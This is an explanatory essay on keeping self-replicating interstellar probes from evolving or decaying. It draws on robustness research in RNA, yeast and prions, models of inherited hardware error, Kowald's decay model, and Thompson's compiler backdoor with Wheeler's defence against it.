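| Origin of the sequence | First shape | Second shape |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence with this shape | 0.184 | 0.158 |
| Evolved, only the most stable shape counted | 0.412 | 0.311 |
| Evolved, time in every shape counted | 0.456 | 0.430 |

Selection for heat tolerance increased tolerance of mutation, but more than half of the rise in both columns happened without that selection. A population that is large enough and mutates often enough tends to gather around sequences whose mutants also work.

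One of Ancel and Fontana's examples shows how tolerance to heat and tolerance to mutation are connected. Changing a single unit in a short molecule strengthened its pairing and raised the time it spent in its main shape from 52% to 88%. A particular mutation that would have switched the original molecule to a different shape did not change the shape of the strengthened one. Ancel and Fontana also tested 19 alternatives to one common shape. For 18 of them, sequences that already took the alternative shape some of the time were between 2.7 and 15.8 times as likely as other sequences to have single mutants that settled into it. They described this evidence as anecdotal, but the connection makes physical sense because heat and mutation act on the same bonds.

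The heat-tolerant populations stopped improving well short of the target because so few mutations gave them a new shape, but a designer shouldn't count on masking to stop evolution. More than half of all single changes still altered the shape in both of the heat-tolerant sequences above, and the populations kept accumulating hidden changes. Wagner (2014), in *Mutational Robustness Accelerates the Origin of Novel RNA Phenotypes through Phenotypic Plasticity*, concludes that robustness helps new shapes evolve faster.

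Szöllősi and Derényi (2008), in *Congruent evolution of genetic and environmental robustness in microRNA*, studied natural molecules called microRNAs, which are short pieces of RNA that regulate genes. Cells cut them out of longer molecules that fold into a hairpin. Borenstein and Ruppin had argued that these hairpins evolved their tolerance of mutation directly. Szöllősi and Derényi compared each of 3,641 hairpin sequences with an average of more than 800 random sequences that fold into the same shape. Hairpins that ranked high for tolerance of heat also tended to rank high for tolerance of mutation, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match.

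The strength of that result depends on how heat tolerance is measured. With the simpler measure of folding energy, the correlation was only 0.217. Szöllősi and Derényi prefer their own measure because a hairpin can probably work in a shape close to the ideal one. This is reasonable, but their measures of heat tolerance and mutation tolerance use the same definition of closeness, which may raise the correlation between them. They argue separately that mutation tolerance was a by-product, because selection can favour it directly only if the population size multiplied by the mutation rate per unit is well above one, and in animals and plants that figure is far below one.

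The link is weaker for whole organisms. *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast* (Lehner, 2010) used data on 4,656 yeast strains, each missing one gene, to compare the number of environments in which a strain grew poorly with the number of second mutations that killed or weakened it. The rank correlation was 0.39. Two laboratories' measurements of environmental tolerance agreed no better than that, so noise in the data probably makes the link look weaker than it is.

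Lehner also mentions Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold and protects cells against both environmental and genetic change. In 1998, Suzanne Rutherford and Susan Lindquist showed that Hsp90 had been hiding the effects of mutations that fruit flies already carried. When they weakened Hsp90, these mutations caused visible deformities. *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* identifies more than 300 yeast gene products that also protect against environmental variation.

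A probe's repair system could hide errors as Hsp90 does. If it filed down any pin that didn't fit, it would correct pins that the blueprint described wrongly as well as pins that the machinery had made badly. Offspring would keep inheriting the blueprint's wrong width, and the error would appear only when the filing tool broke.

### Where the link breaks down

Adaptation to an environment does not always make organisms more tolerant of mutation. In *Mutational robustness changes during long-term adaptation in laboratory budding yeast populations*, Johnson, Desai and Cooper (2022) put the same 91 mutations into 144 yeast strains taken from different stages of an evolution experiment lasting 8,000 to 10,000 generations. In a rich medium at 30°C, the mutations became more harmful on average as the yeast adapted, and the trend was significant in four of the six populations. In a different medium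 at 37°C, there was no consistent change. But each population lived in constant conditions, so the experiment did not select for the ability to cope with many kinds of disturbance.

Mendonça, Alves and Pereira-Leal (2011), in *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution*, compared 308 free-living species of bacteria with 69 that live as parasites or partners of other organisms, where conditions are more predictable. In the free-living bacteria, 22% of protein families had only one member, compared with 48% in the others. Their simulations of gene loss produced at most 43%, even when they accounted for which genes were essential. They concluded that the bacteria in more predictable conditions had lost backup genes because they needed them less. This supports the link between the two tolerances, since backups help in a changing environment and also hide mutations.

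Removing backups may not expose every error, however. Cohen, Oberhardt and colleagues (2016) found in *Essential Genes Embody Increased Mutational Robustness to Compensate for the Lack of Backup Genetic Redundancy* that essential genes in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, which lack backups, have sequences in which a random change is less likely to spoil the protein. If a probe's designers remove a spare controller and make the remaining one sturdier to compensate, the probe could hide blueprint errors just as well as before.

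There are good reasons to doubt that a probe would follow the pattern of evolved systems. An RNA molecule is both blueprint and machine, so heat and mutation disturb the same object, whereas a probe's blueprint is separate from its arms and engines. Evolving organisms also had no original genome to check copies against, as a probe could, so selection acted on a mutation only through its effect on the organism. And a correlation of 0.39 leaves many exceptions, which an engineer can look for deliberately. The biological evidence suggests that designers who concentrate on durability will probably increase masking unintentionally, but not that they have to accept it.

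### Making damage more harmful

Some organisms do the opposite of masking and are extremely sensitive to mutation. Krakauer and Plotkin (2002) call this "antiredundancy" in *Redundancy, antiredundancy, and the robustness of genomes*. They observe it in large populations with high mutation rates and in the rapidly dividing cells of larger organisms. They find that if redundancy lowers fitness, large populations will evolve ways of removing mutants, which protects the original type. But in Sanjuán and Nebot's summary of the theory, selection should favour tolerance of mutations in small populations.

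Whether masking faults helps a population depends on the population's size. Suppose one copy in a thousand acquires a fault. If the fault reduces its carriers' offspring by 1%, it will build up in a large population until about 10% of members carry it, and the population will lose 10% of 1%, or 0.1%, of its reproduction. If the fault is fatal, only the one new copy in a thousand carries it, and the loss is again 0.1%. Backups that turn a fatal fault into a mild one therefore don't change average reproduction in the long run, and if they take any resources away from reproduction, a population without them does better. This holds only if there are enough sound members to replace the dead ones, and a small population may not have them.

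Elephant cells have this kind of sensitivity. The protein p53 can make a cell with damaged DNA stop dividing or kill itself. Humans have one gene for it, and elephants have about 20, most of them shortened copies. Elephant cells kill themselves more readily than human cells after DNA damage, which may help explain why such large animals have so little cancer. The extra genes are repeated parts, but they make each cell more fragile. Similarly, if any one checker can block construction, adding checkers makes a probe less likely to reproduce.

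A mission of 100 billion replications might start with only a few probes but would eventually have many. Its designers would want to remove altered probes at both stages, even if this slowed growth, and the controllers' vote could help. In flight, the probe follows the majority of its controllers. Before it reproduces, it replaces any controller that keeps losing the vote with a new one built from the same section of the blueprint. If the new controller agrees with the others, the old one had probably worn out. If it makes the same mistake, the section is probably wrong. The probe can then keep operating on the majority vote, but it builds no offspring, so it doesn't pass on the error.

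This test finds only errors that have an effect while the probe is running it. Hayden (2015) found that some mutations in an RNA enzyme have no effect when magnesium is plentiful but change its activity when magnesium is scarce. A controller's description could similarly contain an error that has no effect until a probe visits an unusually cold asteroid, perhaps thousands of generations after the error arose.

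### Checking the text instead of the machine

Masking defeats a brittle blueprint that depends on the machine failing, but the blueprint check still works because it compares the text's fingerprint with the original and never has to run a controller. The flipped bit in section B changes the fingerprint even though the other two controllers would have outvoted B. A pin width of 40.01 millimetres changes it too, just as a width of 4 would.

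Inspecting the finished offspring can't replace checking the blueprint's text. A probe with only two good controllers would still pass a test flight, and a gauge would pass any pin within the permitted range. To catch every blueprint error by inspection, the parent would have to reject offspring for faults that the machine can easily survive. If the parent checks the text instead, designers can use separate descriptions, backups of a different design and loosely fitting parts, and the probe will still refuse to build from an altered blueprint.

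Masking matters again if the check mistakenly approves an altered copy. In the earlier example, with an error load of 0.001 and one mistaken approval in a billion, the chance that at least one altered copy would pass during the mission was about 10%. If half of all blueprint errors left a machine able to reproduce, the chance of getting an altered probe that could reproduce would be about 5%. If only 1% of errors did, the chance would be about 0.1%. Scrambling the stored text would lower it much further.

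## Defects that pass from machine to machine while the blueprint stays the same

In hardware-borne inheritance, a physical defect passes from parent to offspring while the blueprint stays unchanged. The blueprint check can't detect this because it covers only the blueprint, not the machine that builds from it. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher, that a robot arm with a construction error might tend to build arms with the same error. Suppose the arm's gripper should have three fingers but one is missing. With two fingers it can't hold the small bolts that fasten the third, so every gripper it assembles also has only two. The blueprint still specifies three fingers, and its fingerprint still matches.

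Yudkowsky compared such defects with prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle also quote, he imagined a manufacturing defect that does not break a lever arm but appears in every lever arm that the defective one helps make.

### Inheritance without a text

The best-known prion, a misfolded protein, causes BSE in cattle and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in people. According to *Mutation and Selection of Prions* (Weissmann, 2012), normal molecules of the protein join the ends of a misfolded fibre and take on its shape. The gene for the protein does not change.

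Yeast cells pass prions to their descendants. According to *Modelling human proteostasis and organelle homeostasis disorders in yeast*, Brian Cox discovered in 1965 an inherited trait, called PSI+, that was not on any chromosome. The trait makes cells read past the points in a gene's message where protein-building should stop. In 1994 Reed Wickner proposed that PSI+ and a similar trait, URE3, were prions. Guanidine hydrochloride, a simple chemical, rids a cell of URE3.

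The single-celled *Paramecium* inherits part of its surface in a similar way. Rows of beating hairs, called cilia, cover the cell, and each hair grows from a small base. *Cytoplasmic Inheritance of the Organization of the Cell Cortex in Paramecium Aurelia* (Beisson and Sonneborn, 1965) reports experiments in which some cells passed backward-facing rows to their descendants with no genetic change. *Origins of cellular geometry* explains that a new base always forms at a fixed angle to an existing one, so a backward row grows by adding more backward bases. Researchers could start such a row by grafting a small piece of the surface the wrong way round, and some lines of cells kept their backward rows for hundreds of divisions.

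Certain cell membranes also need an existing piece of the same membrane to grow. *A New Replicator* explains that these membranes contain machinery that imports specific molecules, including the machinery's own parts.

In all these cases an old structure guides the formation of a new one of the same kind. A probe is at risk wherever its parts do the same, and Freitas and Merkle include among their questions for designers whether individual parts can pass on information independently of the whole machine. Designers could find out by drawing a diagram of which parts help to make which. A drill that never helps to make a drill can't pass on its bent shaft. But if the arm assembles the lathe and the lathe cuts the arm's bearings, an error in the bearings can reappear in the next generation.

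### How an inherited error grows or fades

Let e(n) be the error in one dimension of the arm in generation n, measured in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). Each new arm has some new error, a, plus a share, b, of the error in the arm that built it:

e(n+1) = a + b × e(n)

If a is 1 micrometre and b is 0.5, the errors in successive generations are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and they settle at 2. Whenever b is below 1, the error settles at a/(1 − b), which is 10 micrometres if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, the error grows without limit. Starting from a perfect arm, with a at 1 micrometre:

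| Share inherited (b) | Error after 10 generations | Error after 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | settles at 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | settles at 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | grows by 1 per generation |
| 1.1 | 16 | 1,164 | grows faster and faster |

The value of b depends on how the old part affects the new one. If the arm presses each new part against a worn stop, the whole offset transfers and b is about 1. If a linkage halves every movement before it reaches the cutting tool, b is about 0.5. The value can exceed 1 when the defect disturbs the work. For example, a loose bearing lets the cutter wobble, so the next bearing comes out even looser.

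The table assumes that new errors always point the same way. If they are random, with a typical size of 1 micrometre, they partly cancel. At b = 1 the total error would then still grow without limit, but much more slowly, typically reaching about 141 micrometres after 20,000 generations instead of 20 millimetres.

### A tolerant machine gives drift more time

Fault tolerance lets an arm work with a larger error, but it does not reduce b. If b is 0.9, the extra tolerance may be enough. An arm that tolerates 5 micrometres fails in the seventh generation, but one that tolerates 20 never fails, because the error settles at 10 micrometres.

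If b is 1.1, extra tolerance only postpones the failure. An arm that tolerates 10 micrometres works through generation 7, and one that tolerates 100 micrometres works through generation 25. If each working probe leaves 1.6 offspring that reproduce, the first lineage has about 27 members in its last working generation and the second has about 127,000. The higher tolerance is good for a mission that needs only 25 generations, but it weakens the designers' control over the lineage because thousands of probes reproduce with a serious, undetected defect.

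Designers can avoid this by setting two limits. A working arm may drift by up to 100 micrometres before the probe retires it, but the parent rejects any new arm that is more than 5 micrometres out. The machine then tolerates as much wear as before, and the parent catches inherited errors early. This works only if the gauge has not drifted along with the arm.

### Orgel's catastrophe and Kowald's probes

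The chemist Leslie Orgel raised the biological version of this problem in 1963. Cells build proteins with ribosomes, which themselves contain proteins that ribosomes build. A ribosome that makes mistakes might build ribosomes that make more of them, until the cell can't produce working proteins, an outcome that became known as the error catastrophe. Orgel (1970) published a correction to the argument, and according to Kowald, models from 1974 and 1975 found that each generation of ribosomes is worse than the last if accuracy is below a critical level, while the error rate settles if accuracy is above it. These outcomes correspond to b above 1 and b below 1, respectively. Kowald says living cells normally stay above the critical accuracy.

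Cells make proteins much less accurately than they copy DNA. *Premature aging in mice with error-prone protein synthesis* gives an average error rate of about 1 in 10,000 for ribosomes, compared with 1 in 100 million for copying DNA. About 4% of proteins with 400 amino acids therefore contain a mistake, yet cell lineages have lasted for billions of years. A probe's workshop may likewise be much less accurate than its copying of the blueprint, as long as the workshop's errors don't lead to more and more errors.

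Biologists still argue about whether ribosomes become less accurate as a body ages. *Translational fidelity and longevity are genetically linked* says that many experiments failed to find more faulty proteins in old cells, and *Translation fidelity coevolves with longevity* describes tests from the 1980s on human cells, rat livers and mouse livers that found no significant increase. But *Proteostasis and ageing dissidence* states that errors do increase with age. Even if errors do increase within one body, that is different from a runaway increase that continues from parent to offspring.

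Kowald applied the idea to probes and stressed that the decay needs no change to a single bit in the probe's computers. In his toy model, a probe's level of function in generation n is

S(n) = qⁿ

where q is the share of function that each generation keeps. Replication takes longer as function declines:

T(n) = k/(S(n) − 0.1)

Reproduction stops when function falls to 10%. Kowald's failing lineage, which halts after 45 generations, has q at 0.95 and a k that makes the first replication take 500 years. By the 20th generation, replication takes about 1,600 years. With the usual 500-year crossings, the expansion slows long before it reaches its limit of 225 light years:

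| Distance from home | Time with decay | Time without decay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 light years | 29,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 200 light years | 143,000 years | 40,000 years |
| 225 light years | never | 45,000 years |

Function in this model eventually falls to 10% for any q below 1, so the model can't show that decay is likely. Kowald acknowledges this and uses the model only to illustrate the effects of decay. He expects decay for economic reasons. A more precise probe takes longer to replicate because it rejects more parts and has to build more inspection equipment. Very crude machinery is slow too, so replication is fastest at some intermediate accuracy, which Kowald argues is too low for probes to reproduce indefinitely. Designers have limited resources and want results within their own lives, which he generously puts at a few thousand years at most. They also care less about more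 distant stars, which pose less of a threat and are less likely to yield anything new. Rational designers would therefore build probes that eventually die out, leaving each civilisation with a small sphere of probes around it, which would explain why we see none.

### Would designers accept the decay?

Kowald's own figures provide a test of this claim. Over the first three replications and crossings, about 3,100 years, the decaying probes take an average of 530 years to build an offspring. Probes that never decayed would keep up if precision added no more than 6% to the original 500-year build time. Over the first twenty, the decaying probes average about 950 years, so precision could add 90%. Designers who care only about the next three thousand years might therefore accept decay, while those who care about the next thirty thousand would accept much slower replication to avoid it. The claim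 depends on how much precision would slow a probe, which nobody knows, as well as on how long the designers live.

The decay must also be severe to explain an empty galaxy. If each generation loses 0.01% of its function instead of 5%, the lineage still dies out, but only after about 23,000 generations, which is enough to cross the galaxy. With the first replication again at 500 years, the crossing takes about 66 million years instead of 20 million. Kowald thinks designers would choose from a range of accuracies according to their wealth and their interest in exploration. His explanation requires all of them to choose from the lower part of that range, since one patient civilisation could fill the galaxy.

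Another weakness is that he treats accuracy as a single quantity, although a designer can change a and b separately. Crude tools that add 10 micrometres of new error per generation but pass on only half of the old error settle at 20 micrometres. Fine tools that add only 1 micrometre but pass on all of the old error exceed 20 micrometres in the 21st generation and keep getting worse. Designers who want a long-lived lineage therefore need to limit how much old error each generation passes on, but they don't need precision throughout the workshop.

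Some designers might want decay because it would limit a runaway lineage. But the blueprint check and any circuit that limits replication would decay too, and either might fail long before the probe loses the ability to reproduce.

### Measuring against something the parent did not make

To lower b, the parent can measure each new part and correct it. Suppose it removes 90% of any error it finds. An arm with a at 1 micrometre and b at 1.1 would then follow

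e(n+1) = 0.1 × (1 + 1.1 × e(n))

Each machine now inherits 0.11 times its parent's error instead of 1.1 times, so the error settles at about 0.11 micrometres. This works only if the gauge doesn't have the same error as the arm.

The parent can keep the two separate by rebuilding its standard of length from physics, as proposed earlier for worn gauges. This is commonly done with an interferometer, which splits a laser beam and recombines it, so that bright and dark bands pass a detector as a mirror moves. With the red light of a helium-neon laser, each new bright band marks about 0.32 micrometres of movement, so a 40-millimetre elbow pin is about 126,000 bands wide. That number can go in the blueprint, where the fingerprint protects it, and the parent can use the laser to turn it back into a length. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* says that errors in information, which are discrete,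 need different remedies from physical errors, which tend to be gradual. The laser lets the parent use protected information to control a physical dimension.

The instrument can still be wrong. If it misreads by 2 micrometres, the arm's error will settle at about 2 micrometres. That error won't grow as long as each generation calibrates its own instrument against the atomic standard rather than against the parent's instrument.

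A probe could also use references that don't require lasers. Machinists can make a flat surface by rubbing three metal plates against each other in pairs. Two plates may fit together because one bulges where the other is hollow, but three fit in every pairing only if all are flat. Pure substances melt at known temperatures, so a probe could use them to check its furnace thermometer. Heated atoms emit light that identifies them, so a probe can test the composition of an alloy without a sample from home.

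These methods catch defects only in the properties that designers thought to measure, and finding a defect doesn't repair it. A parent whose own gripper has only two fingers can detect that a new gripper is missing its third, but it needs a tool other than its own gripper to attach one.

### When a defect becomes something selection can use

A lineage whose arms get worse until they fail is decaying rather than evolving. Evolution by selection needs differences between probes that last for many generations and affect how many offspring they leave. When b is below 1, differences don't last. At b = 0.9, an unusual error of 10 micrometres shrinks to 5 in about seven generations. If the error gives its carriers 3% more offspring at first, and this benefit shrinks along with the error, their line ends up about a third larger than it would have been and then gains no further advantage.

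*A New Replicator* describes a similar contrast in models of early life. In one model, primitive cells pass on genes as intact units, and the population can respond to steady selection if there aren't too many genes. In another, called GARD, droplets pass on only their mixture of molecules, which isn't stable enough for the population to respond.

The two-fingered gripper is more worrying than the worn bearing because its defect doesn't fade from one machine to the next. It builds another gripper with exactly two fingers, just as a backward row of cilia on *Paramecium* adds more backward bases. A defect of this kind could last as long as a blueprint error.

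Yudkowsky doubted that selection on such defects would have much effect. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, he imagined a nanodevice that copies itself every 1,000 seconds. Because of a lucky defect, the device's offspring need one fewer carbon atom and copy themselves every 999.99999 seconds, an advantage of one part in 100 million. In Price's equation, the covariance between the defect and reproduction would therefore be tiny. If both types kept doubling, the faster one would need about 3,200 years, or 100 million generations, to double its numbers relative to the other. Yudkowsky expected the devices to run out of material long before that.

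The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the size of the benefit, and saving one atom is a very small one. Suppose instead that a two-fingered gripper can't assemble the survey telescope, and that a probe without a telescope skips fifty years of surveying. Its generations take 950 years instead of 1,000. If each probe leaves 1.6 offspring that reproduce, the defective line gains a factor of 1.6 on the normal line every 19,000 years. After a million years of unrestricted growth, that factor is about 50 billion. Limited material would prevent growth on that scale, but the defect would have a large advantage wherever the two types competed. Yudkowsky's example also assumes far fewer generations than interstellar probes would have.

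Experiments with real prions show that selection can act without genetic change. Weissmann describes experiments in which researchers transferred prions from mouse brains to cultured cells. At first the prions could multiply in the presence of the drug swainsonine. As they kept growing without the drug, variants that were sensitive to it but multiplied faster took over. When the researchers added the drug to cells with sensitive prions, a resistant population appeared after a few rounds of growth, and it became sensitive again after they removed the drug. About 0.5% of the prions adapted to cell culture were resistant before any exposure to the drug.

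To find out whether new variants were arising, researchers started populations from single prions. At first, these populations could not become resistant. Most gained the ability after 31 to 86 doublings, but at least one of nine still lacked it after 116. The protein's sequence stayed the same throughout, and only its folding varied. *Eco-evolutionary trade-offs in the dynamics of prion strain competition* calls this a form of Darwinian evolution in which the clumps of protein are the replicators.

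This is stronger evidence than Yudkowsky's example, but it doesn't show that prions can build complex adaptations. Most of the variants Weissmann describes changed back easily, and they mainly affected where and how fast the prions could multiply. Prions also reproduce inside a host they may kill, which suggests a second danger for a probe. If several arms in one workshop build more arms, a defect that makes an arm build faster could spread through the workshop even if it harms the probe.

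Yeast researchers disagree about whether inherited hardware changes ever help the whole organism. Byers and Jarosz (2014), in *Pernicious Pathogens or Expedient Elements of Inheritance*, argue that prions can produce beneficial traits. *Prion-like domains as epigenetic regulators, scaffolds for subcellular organization* cites a survey of 690 wild strains in which 10 carried the prion PSI+, 43 carried a second type and 6 a third, and some strains with prions coped better with stress. Another team could not reproduce several of the PSI+ benefits. *Anti‐Prion Systems in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* considers PSI+ and URE3 diseases, because most variants are toxic or lethal. *How Do Yeast Cells Contend with Prions?* argues that helpful prions should be common in the wild, because prions arise spontaneously at a rate of about one in 100,000 or one in a million, so the yeast on a single grape probably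 includes a cell with one. Yet researchers found neither PSI+ nor URE3 in 70 wild strains.

That argument is persuasive about the average prion, but less so about one that helps only under occasional stress, since such a prion could be rare in the wild and still sometimes useful. Both sides accept that yeast cells inherit these changes. For probes, it would be somewhat reassuring if nearly all such defects were harmful, but over 100 billion replications even a very small share of useful ones could matter.

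### A faulty checker that builds faulty checkers

An inherited defect is most dangerous in the blueprint checker. Suppose the parent tests each new checker by comparing its answers on some texts with those of its own checker. If the parent's checker is stuck at "permit", it approves every text. A sound new checker rejects the bad ones, so the parent scraps it as broken and keeps building until it gets one that also approves everything. The test then selects the faulty checkers it was meant to remove. Failing closed doesn't help, because that protects against a checker that breaks, while here the test leads the parent to install one that always permits.

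At first the offspring are otherwise normal, and their blueprints are perfect. But nothing now stops blueprint errors from accumulating. At the same growth rate as before, the lineage has about 12,000 members after 20 generations. If the error load is 0.001, about 240 of them have at least one altered line in their blueprints, assuming the alterations don't affect reproduction. Scrambling would still stop nearly all of these machines, but only while the decryption hardware works as designed.

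Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the software version of this problem in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code, the text that programmers write, into instructions that a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates and use the old version to translate the new one. Thompson showed how to make two alterations to a compiler. The first added a secret password whenever the compiler translated the program that checks passwords. The second added both alterations whenever it translated a compiler. He could then remove every trace of them from the source code, and each new compiler made from that source with the old compiler would still contain them.

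The source code corresponds to the probe's blueprint and the working compiler to its hardware. In both cases, inspecting the text can't reveal what the existing machine adds when it builds from that text. But Thompson's compiler was a deliberate attack, designed to recognise the programs it had to alter. A random fault is very unlikely to make a checker recognise a test and work correctly only while being tested, so ordinary tests should work much better against accidents than against sabotage.

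The first remedy is to test a new checker against correct answers specified in the blueprint, instead of relying on the parent's own results. The hash function makes this easier, because a checker that skips part of the text will almost certainly calculate the wrong fingerprint for the good blueprint and block construction. The faults that wrongly permit construction are therefore mostly in the small circuit that compares the two fingerprints. The parent can give that circuit 256 false fingerprints, each with a different bit changed, and require it to reject them all. This takes seconds, since the probe doesn't have to read the blueprint again. Testing the complete checker on an altered text would also catch a stuck wire after the comparison circuit.

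The parent's testing equipment may also be faulty, so a second remedy is to compare checkers that the probe built independently. In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed a method of this kind for compilers, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose a programmer suspects compiler A but has its source code. She compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, B. The result should behave like A, though its instructions may differ because B produced them. She then uses the result to compile A's source again. If A has not been tampered with and compilers always produce the same output from the same input, this second result should match A bit for bit. Tampering in A would escape detection only if B had been tampered with in a compatible way.

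A probe can compare what two pieces of hardware do, even if they don't match atom for atom. It could have two small workshops, one making checkers from vacuum tubes and the other from relays, with neither using tools or gauges made by the other. Each workshop's checker examines the blueprint, and both must approve it before construction begins. From time to time, the workshops also build each other's design. If one workshop's relay checker approves a test text that the other's rejects, the fault lies in how one of the workshops built its checker, because both worked from the same description. The disagreement may not show which workshop made the error, but the probe can stop reproducing until tests with known answers identify it.

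The tests have to be regular because a fault in one workshop, like a masked blueprint error, can persist until the other workshop develops one too. Without tests, if each workshop has a one-in-a-million chance per generation of starting to make checkers that permit everything, about one probe in 10,000 will have the fault in both workshops after 10,000 generations. If the parent tests both workshops before every build and repairs any fault it finds, an old fault can't still be there when a new one appears.

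## Repair copies, learned settings and updates: when the blueprint may be rewritten

A probe that keeps itself working for centuries has to record new data. Its workshops need copies of the drawings for the spare parts they make, its arms need settings that suit how each one was built, and its designers may send a correction if they find a mistake in the blueprint long after launch. In each case, the designers have to decide whether the probe's offspring may inherit the data.

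### A master copy for reproduction

A workshop that makes elbow pins could read the pin's dimensions from the stored blueprint every time, but frequent reading can damage the blueprint. In ordinary magnetic core memory, as Ellery explains, reading a ring resets it, so the memory has to write the bit back. A faulty write-back circuit could therefore corrupt the blueprint even when the probe is only making a spare part.

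It is safer to give the workshop a working copy of only the sections it uses and to keep a sealed master copy of the whole blueprint for reproduction. Text normally goes only from the master to the working copies. The scrubber must still write to the master to correct bits flipped by radiation, but it can be limited to writing a block only if the result matches the fingerprint that the designers supplied for that block. A block edited to widen a pin for one worn socket would fail that test. If every stored version of a block in the master is unreadable, the probe can restore it from a workshop's copy, provided the fingerprint matches.

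Ellery suggests core rope memory, which can be read without altering its wires, for a program that will never change. But at the 2.5 million bits per cubic metre he gives, a billion-bit master copy would fill 400 cubic metres, far more than the tightly packed rings imagined earlier.

The seal is needed even with the blueprint check, because the check sometimes fails to reject a bad copy. In the earlier example, there was about a 10% chance that an altered copy would pass during the mission. Suppose working copies pick up errors 100 times as fast because the workshops use them constantly. If parents copied those instead, the error load would rise from 0.001 to 0.1, and about ten altered copies would pass.

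### Germ cells and body cells

Animals similarly separate their germ line from their body cells, and Kirkwood's theory of ageing relies on this division. Biologists call it the Weismann barrier, after August Weismann, who argued in the late nineteenth century that only germ cells, which give rise to eggs and sperm, pass anything on to the next generation. According to *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease*, germ cells should therefore maintain their DNA much better than body cells.

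Measurements support this. *Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice* (Milholland, Dong and colleagues, 2017) reports sequencing fibroblasts, a type of connective-tissue cell, and finding a mutation rate almost 100 times that of the germ line in both species. That ratio may not hold for the whole body, because mutation rates differ at least tenfold between types of human cell, according to *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*. All these cells have access to the same repair machinery, which is encouraging for designers because it suggests that the same equipment can protect some stored information much better than the rest, depending on how the machine treats it.

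*Similarities and differences in patterns of germline mutation between mice and humans* puts the human germline rate at 1.22 × 10⁻⁸ per position per generation, or about 71 new mutations in each genome. A rate 100 times higher would produce about 7,000. The mouse germline mutates 13 times as fast per year as the human germline, but mice have only about 20 new mutations per generation because their generations are short. A probe with a generation of 1,000 years could accumulate many errors per generation even at a low yearly rate.

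Human DNA copying would be far too inaccurate for a brittle blueprint. At an error load of 71, only about 1.5 × 10⁻³¹ of copies would be error-free. People tolerate this error rate because most mutations do no noticeable harm.

The germ line is also not a sealed master, because the cells that produce sperm keep dividing. *Sperm sequencing reveals extensive positive selection in the male germline* found that sperm gained 1.67 mutations per year of age in 81 samples from men aged 24 to 75. In 40 genes, the mutations showed signs of selection within the testis, and most of these genes are linked to developmental disorders or a tendency to cancer in children. A mutation that helps a sperm-producing cell multiply can spread there even if it harms the child. As a result, 3 to 5% of the sperm of middle-aged and older men carry a disease-causing mutation. A probe can avoid this because its master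 does not need to multiply during the machine's life. The parent writes it once, and the scrubber checks every later correction against the original fingerprint.

### Repair units that multiply

The working copies can also cause trouble. Suppose a probe has ten repair units that last about ten years each, and every unit builds its own replacement and copies its instructions into it. An error in its instructions makes one unit neglect its other duties, so it builds 10% more replacements than each of the others. Ignoring chance, its descendants will make up half the units after about 230 years and 93% after 500, and hardly anything else in the probe will get repaired.

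Ellery describes cancer in much the same way, as natural selection among body cells that favours especially cells that have lost their DNA repair. Freitas and Merkle quote a paper on the same conflict in which Hoenigsberg argues that animals could evolve only once they could control cells that multiply faster by not performing their functions.

One such control is a counter. Human chromosomes end in repeated stretches of DNA called telomeres, which get shorter with each division, and most cells stop after about 50 divisions. Germ cells have to keep dividing indefinitely, so they rebuild their telomeres with an enzyme called telomerase. According to Ellery, 85 to 90% of human tumours also have active telomerase.

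Ellery proposes a similar counter for self-replicating machines. The memory has a tail of blank cells, and the parent physically removes one before each replication and gives its offspring the shortened tail. He considers this reliable if each machine has one offspring per generation. But giving two offspring tails of the same length requires a second counter, and if the second counter sticks, the machine may keep building without limit. He compares this failure to cancer. As a last defence, he would store a computer virus that overwrites the control networks of any machine that starts a third offspring.

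The tail has another weakness on an interstellar mission. Ellery calculates that 24 generations with two offspring each would produce 424 billion machines, enough for the galaxy. But if every hop is 5 light years, 24 generations reach only 120 light years from home. A tail long enough for probes to cross the galaxy would need about 20,000 cells, and would hardly limit the number of machines.

Counters don't help much with repair units either, because 50 rounds of doubling could still produce far more units than the probe has material for. A better remedy is to prevent lineages by giving each new unit its instructions from a fresh copy of the master, never from the unit that built it. An altered instruction then disappears when its unit wears out. This deals with errors in the instructions, but physical defects that spread from unit to unit would still need the independent tests described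 earlier.

### Settings that fit one machine

Ellery and Eiben plan to control their lunar machine with analogue neural networks, circuits the machine prints from a stored list of weights. Each weight sets how strongly one artificial neuron responds to another. They have shown that a circuit with two neurons, trained in advance, can steer a small desktop robot around obstacles. They would fix all the weights before launch to keep the machine's behaviour known and controlled. But they admit this leaves a quandary, because printed circuits vary slightly and each one needs its weights adjusted.

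The problem is smaller if a probe's adjustments are not passed on to its offspring. Suppose a component typically comes out 3% too strong or too weak, and the probe corrects for this in its settings. If the offspring's error is independent of its parent's, inheriting the parent's correction would raise its typical error from 3% to 4.2%, because it would have its own error plus a correction meant for its parent's. It would do better to start from the blueprint's standard value and calibrate itself. Inherited corrections help only when the correlation between the two machines' errors is above one half. Such a high correlation would be a sign that the parent's tools put the same bias into everything they make, and passing on the correction would hide that bias.

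Ellery and Eiben also describe EvoSphere, a scheme in which new robots spend time in a "nursery" adjusting their behaviour to their bodies before they may reproduce. EvoSphere allows robots to evolve, but a brittle lineage could also use a nursery, as long as no machine passes its learned settings to its offspring.

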